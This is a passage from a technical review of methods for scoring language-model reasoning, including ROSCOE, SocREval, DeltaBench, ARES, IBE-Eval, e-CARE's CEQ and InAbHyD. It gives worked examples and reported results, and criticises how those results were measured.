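The average over all steps is called Faithfulness-Step. A step whose embedding is unrelated to every sentence has a cosine of 0 and still gets 0.5, so most values fall in the upper half of the scale.

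Seven of the 18 scores need a reference chain. Redundancy, for example, measures how closely the chain's worst-matching step aligns with the reference. It therefore penalizes a correct step that is missing from the reference, as WorldTree's original scoring did.

Self-consistency, in the logical family, needs no reference. An NLI model estimates the probability $p_{\text{contr}}$ that two steps contradict each other, and the score is one minus the highest probability for any pair:

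$$\text{Self-Consistency} = 1-\max_{i}\,\max_{j<i}\; p_{\text{contr}}(h_i,h_j)$$

A second score, Source-Consistency, does the same for each pairing of a step with a sentence from the problem. Golovneva and colleagues took the maximum because a single contradiction can ruin an argument.

### A three-step example

Suppose the problem states that the grass is wet this morning and that the sky was clear all night, and asks why the grass is wet. A system writes three steps:

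1. The sky was clear, so it did not rain.
2. The sprinkler must have run during the night.
3. The rain soaked the grass.

Suppose the three steps' highest cosine similarities with the problem are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The step alignments are then 0.90, 0.75 and 0.85, and Faithfulness-Step is 0.83. The absurd third step scores higher than the reasonable second one because it mentions the grass.

Self-consistency does catch the error. The table gives invented contradiction probabilities for this chain and for one that ends differently.

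| Pair of steps | Step 3: "The rain soaked the grass" | Step 3: "The gardener forgot to turn the sprinkler off" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| **Self-consistency** | **0.05** | **0.95** |

The second chain gets 0.95, although the problem doesn't mention a gardener and the sprinkler could have started on a timer. A contradiction check passes any unsupported step that doesn't contradict anything.

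*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a logic puzzle that lists rules for deriving one symbol from another. One step in a reasoning chain uses a rule from AZ to SG that is not on the list. Self-consistency gives that step a perfect 1.00. Source-Consistency gives it 0, but also gives 0 to an earlier step that is correct.

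Checking sentences in pairs also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more. "The key is in the drawer or the car", "The key is not in the drawer" and "The key is not in the car" cannot all be true, but any two of them can.

For abduction, a contradiction check has the advantage of accepting good everyday explanations, most of which an entailment check would reject. It accepts "The sprinkler must have run" as an explanation for a wet lawn, but it would also accept "Aliens watered the lawn".

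### Somers' D

Golovneva and colleagues tested their scores with Somers' D, which measures how well one set of scores reproduces the order of another. With $X$ for the human or known labels, $Y$ for the metric's scores and $\tau$ for Kendall's rank correlation, it is

$$D(Y\mid X)=\frac{\tau(X,Y)}{\tau(X,X)}$$

If chains are labeled only by whether they contain an error, $D$ compares every sound chain with every flawed one. It is the share of pairs in which the sound chain scores higher, minus the share in which the flawed chain does. Three sound chains and two flawed ones make six pairs, so a metric that ranks five correctly and one incorrectly has a $D$ of $5/6-1/6=0.67$.

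$D$ is 1 for a metric that always scores the sound chain higher, 0 for one that scores chains at random, and −1 for one that always scores the flawed chain higher. If the metric's scores have no ties, a $D$ of 0.5 means it scores the sound chain higher in 75% of the pairs. Golovneva and colleagues chose $D$ over Kendall's $\tau$ because yes/no labels produce many ties, which keep $\tau$ below 1 even for a perfect metric.

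### Planted errors

For the first test, Golovneva and colleagues took reference chains from datasets and planted errors in them using 12 rules, such as repeating a step or shuffling the numbers in a calculation. The metrics then had to separate altered chains from unaltered ones without a reference. CTC-Consistency, in the table below, is a 2021 metric of how well the information in two texts matches.

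| Metric | MATH | AQUA | ASDIV | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | EQASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.156 | 0.264 | 0.269 | 0.365 | 0.106 | 0.315 |
| BERTScore | 0.124 | 0.220 | 0.322 | 0.380 | 0.117 | 0.462 |
| CTC-Consistency | 0.282 | 0.157 | 0.396 | 0.310 | 0.513 | 0.270 |
| ROSCOE alignment | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.879 | 0.919 | 0.763 | 1.000 |
| ROSCOE similarity | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.857 | 0.955 | 0.624 | 1.000 |
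| ROSCOE logic | 0.331 | 0.424 | 0.771 | 0.917 | 0.289 | 0.793 |
| ROSCOE language | 0.392 | 0.359 | 0.485 | 0.604 | 0.788 | 0.859 |

ROSCOE's alignment scores are above 0.7 on all six datasets. Of the nine older metrics in the test, only CTC-Consistency scores above 0.5, and only on ProofWriter. However, the older metrics were at a disadvantage. ROUGE-L and BERTScore measure how closely an output resembles a reference, but here they had to compare a solution with the problem it solves.

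ROSCOE also had an advantage because Golovneva and colleagues had trained its embedding model on chains from these datasets, with altered chains as negative examples. When they substituted two embedding models without this training, the alignment scores barely changed on five datasets, but on ASDIV, a set of arithmetic problems, the scores fell from 0.879 to 0.198 with one model and 0.515 with the other.

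### Errors that experts found

The second test used real errors from chains written by versions of GPT-3. Five expert annotators read the chains and marked problems such as missing steps, contradictions and wrong arithmetic. The five datasets cover reading comprehension (DROP), school arithmetic (GSM8K), entailment (e-SNLI) and everyday common sense (COSMOS and SemEval).

| Metric | DROP | GSM8K | e-SNLI | COSMOS | SemEval |
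|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.278 | 0.252 | 0.557 | −0.441 | −0.478 |
| BERTScore | 0.275 | 0.235 | 0.590 | −0.420 | −0.295 |
| ROSCOE alignment | 0.578 | 0.392 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.337 |
| ROSCOE similarity | 0.824 | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.593 | 0.411 |
| ROSCOE logic | 0.584 | 0.345 | 0.531 | 0.444 | 0.372 |
| ROSCOE language | 0.205 | −0.184 | 0.447 | −0.212 | 0.517 |

Most of ROSCOE's correlations are moderate, and those for two of its language scores are negative. The correlations for its alignment scores reach 0.392 on school arithmetic, compared with 0.879 or more on the three mathematical datasets with planted errors. Planted errors are probably easier to find because the rest of the chain still fits the original. When a model makes a mistake of its own, its later steps usually build on it.

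Ignoring ties, ROUGE-L's −0.441 on COSMOS means it scored the flawed chain higher in about 72% of pairs, and its −0.478 on SemEval means it did so in about 74%. One possible reason is that a chain that copies much of the passage shares many words with it without reasoning about it.

### Why the reported figures flatter the metrics

Each figure in these two tables is the best result over several error types. The perfect 1.000 on EQASC comes from scores that detect repeated steps, so it shows that ROSCOE can find a duplicated sentence, not that it can find a bad inference.

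Golovneva and colleagues also left out correlations that were not statistically significant before choosing the best one, which inflates the results for rare errors. Suppose 10 of 200 chains contain a certain error. The $D$ of a metric that gives random scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.19 around zero, and only values beyond about ±0.37 would be significant. With many error types and several scores per family, a few useless scores will be significant by chance.

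Selecting the maximum also makes the negative figures harder to interpret. A maximum can be negative only if every significant correlation was negative, or if Golovneva and colleagues chose the correlation with the largest absolute value. In the second case, ROUGE-L might still correlate positively with the absence of other errors on COSMOS.

*SocREval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) compared ROSCOE with the experts' marks for overall quality, instead of their marks for single errors, on four of the five datasets. The best ROSCOE score without a reference had an average $D$ of 0.26, while the best figures for single error types average 0.62 on the same datasets. Even 0.26 overstates how well ROSCOE would do in practice, because it uses the best ROSCOE score for each dataset, and someone with a new dataset would not know which one to pick.

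Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold below which chains are marked as faulty can work on one dataset and fail on another. On EntailmentBank, a threshold of about 0.95 on one similarity score separates chains with a repeated step from the originals. On EQASC, the same threshold would mark almost every chain as faulty, including the unaltered ones. A good Somers' D does not prevent this, since that statistic depends only on the order of scores within one dataset.

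### SocREval's prompts

SocREval gives GPT-4 the problem, the chain and one worked example, and asks for a mark from 1 ("incomprehensible and wrong") to 5 ("clear and correct"). The method borrows three strategies from the Socratic method of teaching by questions:

- **Definition** spells out the criterion by telling GPT-4 to consider both the explanation and the final answer.
- **Maieutics**, named after Socrates' way of drawing out what a person already knows, has GPT-4 write an analysis of the chain before giving a mark.
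- **Dialectic** has GPT-4 answer the question itself first and take that answer into account.

The full version combines all three. GPT-4 writes its own answer, then the analysis, then the mark. The table gives Somers' D with the experts' marks for overall quality.

| Method | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | COSMOS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ROSCOE score without a reference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
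| GPT-4, simple prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Definition only | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Maieutics only | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Dialectic only | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| All three (SocREval) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

On GSM8K, SocREval matches the best ROSCOE score that uses human-written references (0.81), and on e-SNLI SocREval beats that score (0.43). Rewording the prompt or changing the worked example barely affected the average, and SocREval cost less than 2.1 times as much as the simple prompt.

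Compared with the simple prompt, $D$ rises by 0.34 on e-SNLI and 0.25 on GSM8K but by only 0.03 on COSMOS, which asks about motives and causes in everyday stories and is the closest of the four to abduction. Removing the Dialectic strategy from the full version lowers $D$ from 0.82 to 0.62 on GSM8K but raises it slightly on COSMOS, from 0.42 to 0.45. GPT-4's own solution is a good standard for an arithmetic problem, which usually has one right answer, but a question about somebody's motives can have several good answers, and GPT-4's is only one of them. The Dialectic strategy therefore adds a reference, written by the judge itself, to a method that otherwise has none.

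One published example shows how the written analysis can help GPT-4 catch an error. Two girls each take a sixth of 24 liters of water, and a boy takes 6 liters. The chain subtracts only one girl's share and concludes that 14 liters are left, when the answer is 10. The experts gave the chain a 2. GPT-4 gave it a 4 with the simple prompt, but with Maieutics it noticed the missing share and gave it a 2.

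In the other, a player scores 4 points and then 25% more, for a correct total of 9. The experts rated the chain 5, as did GPT-4 with the simple prompt. With Maieutics, GPT-4 wrote that the second score was wrongly given as 5 when it should be 5, and rated the chain 2.

SocREval gave exactly the same mark as the experts 52% of the time, compared with 48% for the simple prompt. Its main benefit is that it overrates bad chains less, particularly those that end in a wrong answer. ROSCOE can show a reader which step is wrong, but SocREval gives only one mark for the whole chain. ROSCOE's scores also followed the experts' marks more closely for hallucination, redundancy and grammar.

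### Longer reasoning from newer models

He, Zhang and Roth tested GPT-4 only on reasoning by GPT-3 models, which usually wrote a few sentences. Newer reasoning models write much more. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a dataset of 1,236 chains from QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The chains average 4,418 tokens, and annotators with graduate degrees labelled them section by section. The chains often go back over earlier work, but about two thirds of these reflections were useless.

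Self-consistency is badly suited to this kind of text. If a model writes "x is 5" and then correctly changes it to "x is 4", the two steps contradict each other, so the formula gives the chain a near-zero score. Longer chains are also more prone to false alarms because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps. If the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction for one pair in 100, independently of the others, a three-step chain has three pairs and a 3% risk of a false alarm, while a 16-step chain has 120 pairs and a risk of about 70%.

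You et al. ran ROSCOE's two contradiction scores on DeltaBench, with GPT-4o-mini in place of the original NLI model. They measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. Self-Consistency reached 0.571 and Source-Consistency 0.453, both above the roughly 0.42 that results from giving every step the same label. Two scores from ReCEval, another set of reference-free metrics from 2023, reached 0.416 and 0.483. GPT-4o-mini did worst (0.381) when it judged all the steps of a chain at once.

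Their own method, ARES, reached 0.708. It judges each step using only the given facts and the earlier steps that have passed, so an early mistake can't support later steps. ARES runs many random trials and averages the results, so a step with a 0.8 probability of passing is a premise in about 80% of them. On artificial chains of up to 50 steps, ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

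Because ARES uses probabilities, it can give partial credit to a plausible but uncertain inference. In an example from You et al., Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset, and the step "Sarah is going for an evening run" gets 0.85. A chain of several such inferences would score lower with each step, even if each one were reasonable.

ROSCOE did worse in a test with new kinds of planted error. For *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) had five models, including GPT-OSS-20B and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, reason about 8,600 political claims, then damaged the chains with up to six of 14 kinds of change. ROSCOE's alignment and similarity scores had a Somers' D of about 0.10 to 0.14, its logic scores at most 0.05, and its language scores about zero. An LLM judge's Somers'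 D was also near zero. Nandi and colleagues conclude that ROSCOE's scores are closely tied to the errors Golovneva and colleagues designed them for.

Part of the drop from 0.9 comes from a difference in testing. Nandi and colleagues pooled all kinds of change and tested how well the metrics ranked chains by the number of changes, whereas Golovneva and colleagues reported the best result for a single kind of change. Even the new metric that Nandi and colleagues propose reaches only 0.24 to 0.29.

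Three experts also rated 600 chains from existing datasets. The average of ROSCOE's scores had a $D$ of 0.21 on ProofWriter, 0.09 on StrategyQA (general-knowledge questions) and about zero on EntailmentBank and GSM8K. These chains were meant to be of high quality, so they may have differed too little for any metric to rank them well.

SocREval has trouble with newer reasoning too. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested SocREval, ReCEval and a newer step-level method called CaSE on 732 chains about programming tasks by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. All three were close to random at separating correct from incorrect reasoning. Of 1,069 misjudged cases, 709 were bad chains that received high scores. Li and colleagues attribute some of SocREval's errors to the answer that the judge writes for itself, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the chain will agree with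 it and score it as correct. In 97.3% of these errors, SocREval gave wrong reasoning a high score.

He, Li and colleagues found a related weakness. All three reasoning models were worse at finding errors in their own chains than in those of other models, and DeepSeek-R1's F1 score was 36% lower on its own chains.

### Judging steps directly

Most recent work on step-level scoring uses either prompted language models or process reward models, which are trained to score each step. On DeltaBench, the best prompted model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8 out of 100 for finding faulty sections, and the best process reward model had 29.2. Prompted models got worse as chains grew longer. Length affected process reward models less because they read one section at a time.

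Choosing a threshold was a problem here as well. He, Li and colleagues did not trust cut-offs from other datasets, so they flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. If scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 16% of sections, no matter how many are wrong.

Stronger judges did much better on mathematics later in 2025. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts spend over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in solutions to recent competition problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The errors were the models' own. As a judge, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct steps and the accuracy on incorrect steps, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. GPT-4.1 got 56.2%, because weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. The best process reward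 model got 64.2%. Another process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark but only 37.3 on this one.

Later work has kept ROSCOE's categories more than its formulas. *LlamaV-o1* (2025), on reasoning about images, turns the categories into instructions for GPT-4o, which compares each chain with a reference. But separate marks may not give separate information. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a language model marks chains for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Its marks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human annotators' marks, but its marks for the first three criteria had correlations of at least 0.90 with one another, so they are nearly a single score.

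A step can also be correct but unnecessary. Annotators found 27% of the sections in DeltaBench redundant, and *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) notes that process reward models often give high scores to valid but unnecessary steps. People disagree about which steps are necessary. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) gives the example of a WorldTree fact, that a part of something is present in that thing. EntailmentBank's annotators treated it as necessary, while another dataset's annotators did not.

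*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility wherever possible, partly because most problems can be solved in many ways. A program can recompute a sum, run a proof through a proof checker or repeat an agent's tool calls, whichever route the chain takes. These checks don't help with a step such as "The sprinkler must have run during the night", which a grader can only compare with other possible explanations.

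## Choosing the better of two explanations without a reference: IBE-Eval

A wet lawn doesn't prove that the sprinkler ran, but a grader can compare that explanation with its rivals and accept the best one. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, a name that seems to go back to a 1965 paper by Gilbert Harman. IBE-Eval (2024) tries to automate it without a reference by scoring explanations for qualities such as simplicity. An earlier score, published with the e-CARE dataset in 2022, also uses no reference and estimates how much an explanation strengthens the link between a cause and its effect.

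### What "best" means

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Cabrera gives the example of finding one bottle of beer missing from the refrigerator. Thirsty aliens would explain the missing bottle, but Cabrera infers that a spouse drank it. In this form of reasoning, if a hypothesis explains the facts better than any available rival, we infer that it is true or, in more cautious versions, probably true.

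It is hard to say when one hypothesis explains the evidence as well as another. Harman, quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*, suggested asking which hypothesis is simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc and explains more, but he did not spell out these criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) notes that "best explanation" has no straightforward interpretation and that philosophers do not yet understand the usual criteria particularly well.

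Even with an agreed list of criteria, someone has to decide how much each one counts. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reports the view that there may be no privileged weighting, because improving an explanation in one respect can make it worse in another. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), even a single criterion such as simplicity can be measured by parsimony, conciseness or complexity, and these may rank the same explanations differently.

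### How IBE-Eval scores an explanation

*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) applied IBE-Eval to multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. In one question, a balloon expanded, and the possible causes are "I blew into it" and "I pricked it".

IBE-Eval first pairs each option with the observed event as premise and conclusion. If the question is about a cause, the option is the premise and the event is the conclusion. If it is about an effect, the roles are reversed. A language model then writes an argument from premise to conclusion for each option, including the one it finds implausible. Each argument consists of IF-THEN steps, the assumption behind each step, and a short summary.

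Consistency, the first of four criteria, requires the conclusion to follow logically from the premise and the explanation. GPT-3.5 translates the argument into Prolog, a programming language for logic, in which the premise becomes a fact, each step becomes a rule and the conclusion becomes a query. A solver called NLProlog then tries to work backward from the conclusion, rule by rule, to the premise. It can match different terms if their word embeddings are similar. The score is 1 if the solver finds a proof and 0 if it doesn't.

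In ART, strict entailment was too demanding because "a thief broke in" does not entail a messy house. IBE-Eval avoids this problem by allowing the explanation to include the missing rule, such as "if a thief breaks in, the house will be a mess". But a model can invent a rule for a bad explanation just as easily.

Parsimony has two measures. Proof depth is the number of rules that the solver uses. Concept drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the premise nor the conclusion:

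$$\mathrm{Drift} = |\mathrm{Noun}_E - (\mathrm{Noun}_p \cup \mathrm{Noun}_c)|$$

Lower values are meant to be better. The two measures can conflict, since one argument may take many steps without introducing anything new while another introduces three new things in a single step.

Coherence measures how well each IF part supports its THEN part. For each step $s$, an NLI model estimates the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, and IBE-Eval averages the difference over all the steps:

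$$\mathrm{Coherence} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(p_{\text{entail}}(s) - p_{\text{contr}}(s)\right)$$

Uncertainty measures hedging, such as "probably" or "might be". IBE-Eval scores each assumption and the summary with a language model trained on people's ratings of how certain scientific statements sound, then adds the average score of the assumptions to the score of the summary.

IBE-Eval combines the criteria with a linear regression. Dalal and colleagues trained it on questions with known answers, labelling an explanation 1 if it belonged to the correct option and 0 if it didn't. For a new question, IBE-Eval scores both explanations and chooses the option whose explanation scores higher.

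### The balloon question, step by step

For "I blew into it", the published argument is that blowing into a balloon can inflate it, and that inflating a balloon can make it expand. GPT-3.5 translates this into two rules, `inflated_balloon(X) :- blew_into_balloon(X)` and `expanded_balloon(X) :- inflated_balloon(X)`. The solver works back from "expanded" through "inflated" to the premise, "blew into". The translation drops the word "can", so something that may happen becomes something that always happens.

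Suppose the argument for "I pricked it" is that pricking a balloon lets air out, escaping air stretches the rubber, and stretched rubber makes the balloon expand. This argument and the coherence and uncertainty scores below are invented, but depth and drift follow from the IF-THEN steps.

| Criterion | "I blew into it" | "I pricked it" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Proof depth | 2 | 3 |
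| Concept drift | 0 | 2 (air, rubber) |
| Coherence | (0.88 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.86 | (0.77 − 0.55 + 0.56) / 3 = 0.26 |
| Uncertainty | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Both arguments are logically valid, so consistency doesn't distinguish them. The other measures all favor blowing, so IBE-Eval selects it. The false claim that escaping air stretches the rubber lowers the coherence score, but adding three sound steps that score 0.80 each would raise average coherence from 0.26 to 0.53. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide a weak step in a long explanation.

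### Which criteria carried the result

Dalal and colleagues tested IBE-Eval on COPA, a hand-written set of questions about everyday causes and effects, and on 500 questions from e-CARE. GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 wrote the explanations. For comparison, GPT-3.5 also acted as an LLM judge, and people chose the more plausible explanation in a sample of the pairs. The table shows how often each method picked the explanation of the correct answer (%).

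| Method | COPA: GPT-3.5 | COPA: Llama 2 13B | COPA: Llama 2 7B | e-CARE: GPT-3.5 | e-CARE: Llama 2 13B | e-CARE: Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 59 | 47 | 63 | 43 | 61 | 52 |
| IBE-Eval | 77 | 74 | 70 | 74 | 70 | 73 |
| People | 95 | 100 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 92 |

IBE-Eval averages 73% and the judge 54%, while guessing gives 50%. The judge is a weak baseline. Its 43% on e-CARE is about three standard errors below guessing if it saw all 500 questions, which suggests a systematic bias in its choices. IBE-Eval also had the advantage of training on correct answers from the same two datasets. People did far better than either method, although they saw only the two explanations, without the question.

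The next table gives each measure's average accuracy over the six columns above, first alone and then combined with the measures listed before it.

| Measure | Alone (%) | Combined with those above (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Proof depth | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| Concept drift | 61.3 | 67.2 |
| Coherence | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| Uncertainty | 61.8 | 73.0 |

Consistency contributed almost nothing, because the models wrote provable arguments for wrong answers as often as for right ones. Arguments for wrong answers had proofs 6% deeper and concept drift 10% higher on average. Dalal and colleagues call uncertainty the strongest predictor, but it leads concept drift by only half a point. On GPT-3.5's explanations for e-CARE, uncertainty reached 59% and concept drift reached 66%.

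An explanation that the solver cannot prove gets a proof depth of 0, which makes it look simpler than any valid one. The regression can correct for this only because it also receives the consistency score.

IBE-Eval was more accurate on COPA's questions about effects than on its questions about causes when the explanations came from GPT-3.5 or the smaller Llama model. Dalal and colleagues suggest that an event may have many more possible causes than effects. If so, the method is weaker on the questions that require abduction.

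They also report that IBE-Eval's rank correlation with human choices was 0.64, compared with 0.31 for the GPT-3.5 judge. The human raters were co-authors of the paper and agreed well with each other (kappa 0.68). Dalal and colleagues describe 0.31 as statistically insignificant, but it would be significant for the 100 pairs in their sample, so they probably calculated the correlations from about 40 data points or fewer. Because the raters nearly always preferred the explanation of the correct answer, agreement with them is largely another measure of accuracy.

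### e-CARE's score for the link between cause and effect

*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) provides explanations with its questions and proposes a way to score new ones. In one question, Tom holds a copper block and heats it on a fire, and his fingers feel burnt. The explanation is that copper is a good thermal conductor, which also explains why designers put copper tubes in a computer that cools badly. Du and colleagues wanted general explanations, so they gave annotators a general statement and asked for a cause and an effect that it would explain.

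Their Causal Explanation Quality (CEQ) score asks how much stronger the link between cause $C$ and effect $E$ looks once the explanation $X$ is added to either side:

$$\mathrm{CEQ} = \max[\,cs(C+X,\,E),\; cs(C,\,E+X)\,] - cs(C,E)$$

Causal strength, $cs$, comes from word counts in a large corpus. For texts $A$ and $B$ with $N_A$ and $N_B$ words,

$$cs(A,B) = \frac{1}{N_A+N_B}\sum_{w_i \in A,\; w_j \in B}\frac{\mathrm{Count}(w_i,w_j)}{\mathrm{Count}(w_i)\,\mathrm{Count}(w_j)^{0.66}}$$

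The fraction is high for words that often occur together, such as "heat" and "burnt", relative to how common each word is.

Suppose a cause and effect have seven words between them and their word pairs add up to 0.70, so the strength is 0.70/7 = 0.10. Adding "copper conducts heat" to the cause brings in three words and, in this example, 0.60 of word-pair strength. The strength rises to 1.30/10 = 0.13, so CEQ is 0.03. "Copper never conducts heat" has one more word, but if "never" adds no word-pair strength, the strength is 1.30/11 = 0.118 and CEQ is still positive at 0.018. Like the surface-matching metrics, CEQ can give credit to an explanation that is the opposite of the truth.

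Du and colleagues had workers label whether each explanation explained its causal fact. CEQ's correlation with these labels was 0.247, against 0.032 for BLEU and 0.021 for ROUGE. The paper calls these correlations Spearman in the text and Pearson in the table. Only CEQ's correlation was significant, but it accounts for just 6% or so of the variation in the labels. The reported p-values fit a sample of about 100 explanations, which would put CEQ's true correlation between about 0.05 and 0.42.

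Workers accepted 89.5% of the human-written explanations and 20.0% of GPT-2's, while the average CEQ scores were 0.144 and 0.105. CEQ ranks the two correctly but makes them look much closer in quality than they are, as BERTScore did on ART. Another table in the paper gives GPT-2's CEQ as 0.035 alongside the same BLEU, ROUGE and human figures, so one of the two values is probably wrong.

Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*. They collected pairs of causes and effects, each with one statement that strengthens the link and one that weakens it. For example, an earthquake is more likely to cause a country's economic decline if rebuilding is expensive, and less likely to if neighboring countries send enough aid. CEQ rated 83.1% of the strengthening statements as strengthening, but it also rated 82.5% of the weakening ones that way,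 probably because both kinds of statement use words related to the cause and effect.

Cui and colleagues' own metric, CESAR, replaces the word counts with trained embeddings and learns which word pairs matter most. It was correct for 84.6% of the strengthening statements and 75.8% of the weakening ones.

### A right answer with a bad explanation

Dalal and colleagues criticize earlier methods for treating a correct answer as evidence of a good explanation. But their own regression is trained to recognize explanations that belong to correct answers, and their main result is how often it does so. Choosing "Blowing cools the balloon, and cold balloons expand" would count as a success because it supports the right option, although the reasoning is false. IBE-Eval does not check facts, and Dalal and colleagues note that models can write logically consistent but false explanations.

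CEQ has a similar weakness. It starts from a cause and effect that people already know to be linked, and treats any explanation that raises the link's estimated strength as an improvement. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a doctor raises the level of lysozyme in a patient with a bacterial infection. GPT-2 explained that the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* produces lysozyme to kill bacteria. The explanation leaves out what lysozyme does in the patient's body, but it scored 0.193, higher than the average for human-written explanations.

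Picking an answer is also easier than explaining it. On e-CARE, *AbductionBench* reports that Qwen-3.5-27B, reasoning step by step, chose correctly 87.3% of the time, while an LLM judge accepted only 52.7% of the explanations the model wrote. The judge compared them with a reference, so it may have rejected some valid ones.

Some of IBE-Eval's accuracy may come from the explaining model's opinion of the answer. The model saw both options and had to name the more plausible one. If it hedged more when defending the option it doubted, the uncertainty score would reflect that preference, not the quality of either argument. Penalizing hedges is also questionable in abduction, where most conclusions are uncertain. "The sprinkler probably ran" gives the same explanation as "The sprinkler ran" and is more honest, but would get a worse score.

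The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are simple, elegant and unifying, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models learn to produce text that people find compelling, and so may write lovely explanations that are not likely. A short, coherent and confident argument does well on IBE-Eval's criteria whether or not it is true.

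Multiple-choice questions also guarantee that one option is correct. Outside such tests, the higher-scoring explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot", as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put it. Lipton replied that the best explanation must also be good enough to accept. Dalal and colleagues did not test whether IBE-Eval's scores could show when neither explanation is good enough.

The two options in a question are also designed to compete, but real explanations may be compatible, as when rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass. In *Competition for Evidential Support*, Harman points out that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, and calls the question of when hypotheses compete an unsolved problem for inference to the best explanation.

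### Later uses of explanatory criteria

*PEIRCE* (2025) is a system in which language models propose solutions and improve them after criticism. It reuses three of IBE-Eval's criteria (parsimony, coherence and uncertainty) as "soft critiques" for comparing competing explanations, but measures parsimony by concept drift alone.

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, used different criteria to train four small language models. Their reward averages three scores: one for a correct answer, one for the share of observed details that the reasoning addresses, and one for reasoning from the evidence toward an explanation. They chose the last two partly because a model cannot easily raise them by writing more or by hedging.

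This reward can separate good and bad reasoning that reaches the same answer. Early in training, one model chose the correct answer but received a reward of only one third because it addressed none of three observed details and reasoned backward from an assumed explanation. Later it addressed all three and reasoned from the evidence, and received a reward of 1. On 11 tasks outside the training data, where scores again measured final answers, models trained this way averaged 2.7 points higher than models rewarded only for correct answers.

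CEDAR-GRPO gives no credit for the direction of reasoning when a model assumes an explanation and reasons back to the evidence. For questions about causes, IBE-Eval requires this kind of argument, from the candidate cause to the observed event. A judge using CEDAR-GRPO's criteria could therefore mark reasoning down for following IBE-Eval's format.

Simplicity is also still hard to define. *Co-Linguistics* (2026) suggests measuring the parsimony of a scientific theory by the length of its shortest formal description, but notes that this length depends on the language used, such as Python or the proof language Lean. It concludes that no automatic procedure can yet assess a theory's explanatory value, and leaves the final judgment to scientists. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using puzzles whose simplest solution their creators know in advance. GEAR does not look for a single best hypothesis.

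## Checking hypotheses with formal logic: InAbHyD and translated sentences

A researcher can measure the simplicity of an answer directly when the puzzle has a known simplest solution. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, generated such puzzles for a benchmark called InAbHyD (Inductive and Abductive Hypothesis Discovery). Every fact in a puzzle corresponds to a logical formula, so a program can check by proof whether an answer accounts for the observations.

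The formulas are written in first-order logic, which describes objects, their properties and the relations between them. "All cats are cute" becomes $\forall x\,(\mathrm{cat}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{cute}(x))$, meaning that for every $x$, if $x$ is a cat, then $x$ is cute. Names such as "cat" and "cute" are called predicates. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of one formula from others. To grade a hypothesis, the prover adds it to the known facts and tries to prove each observation.

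This removes much of the trouble with wording. "Every cat is cute" and "If something is a cat, it is cute" both translate into the formula above, so they get the same grade. It also needs no reference answer, since an unexpected hypothesis passes if the proofs succeed. An NLI model makes a softer version of the same check. Strict entailment was too demanding for the everyday stories in ART, but the rules in InAbHyD have no exceptions, so strict proof is a fair test there.

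### Invented creatures and missing facts

Each InAbHyD puzzle describes an ontology, a tree of concepts in which every concept is a subtype of the one above it. The concepts have invented names, such as "dalpist" and "rompus", so a model can't rely on prior knowledge of them. People and properties have ordinary names. A tree of height 1 is a single concept. Every concept above the bottom level has two or three subtypes, so a tree of height 4 has between 15 and 40 concepts.

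A program gives the concepts properties and members, then hides some of these facts, which become the answer. For each hidden fact, the program adds about three observations that the fact would explain. The model reads the remaining facts and the observations in English and has to write hypotheses that explain every observation. There are three kinds of hidden facts.

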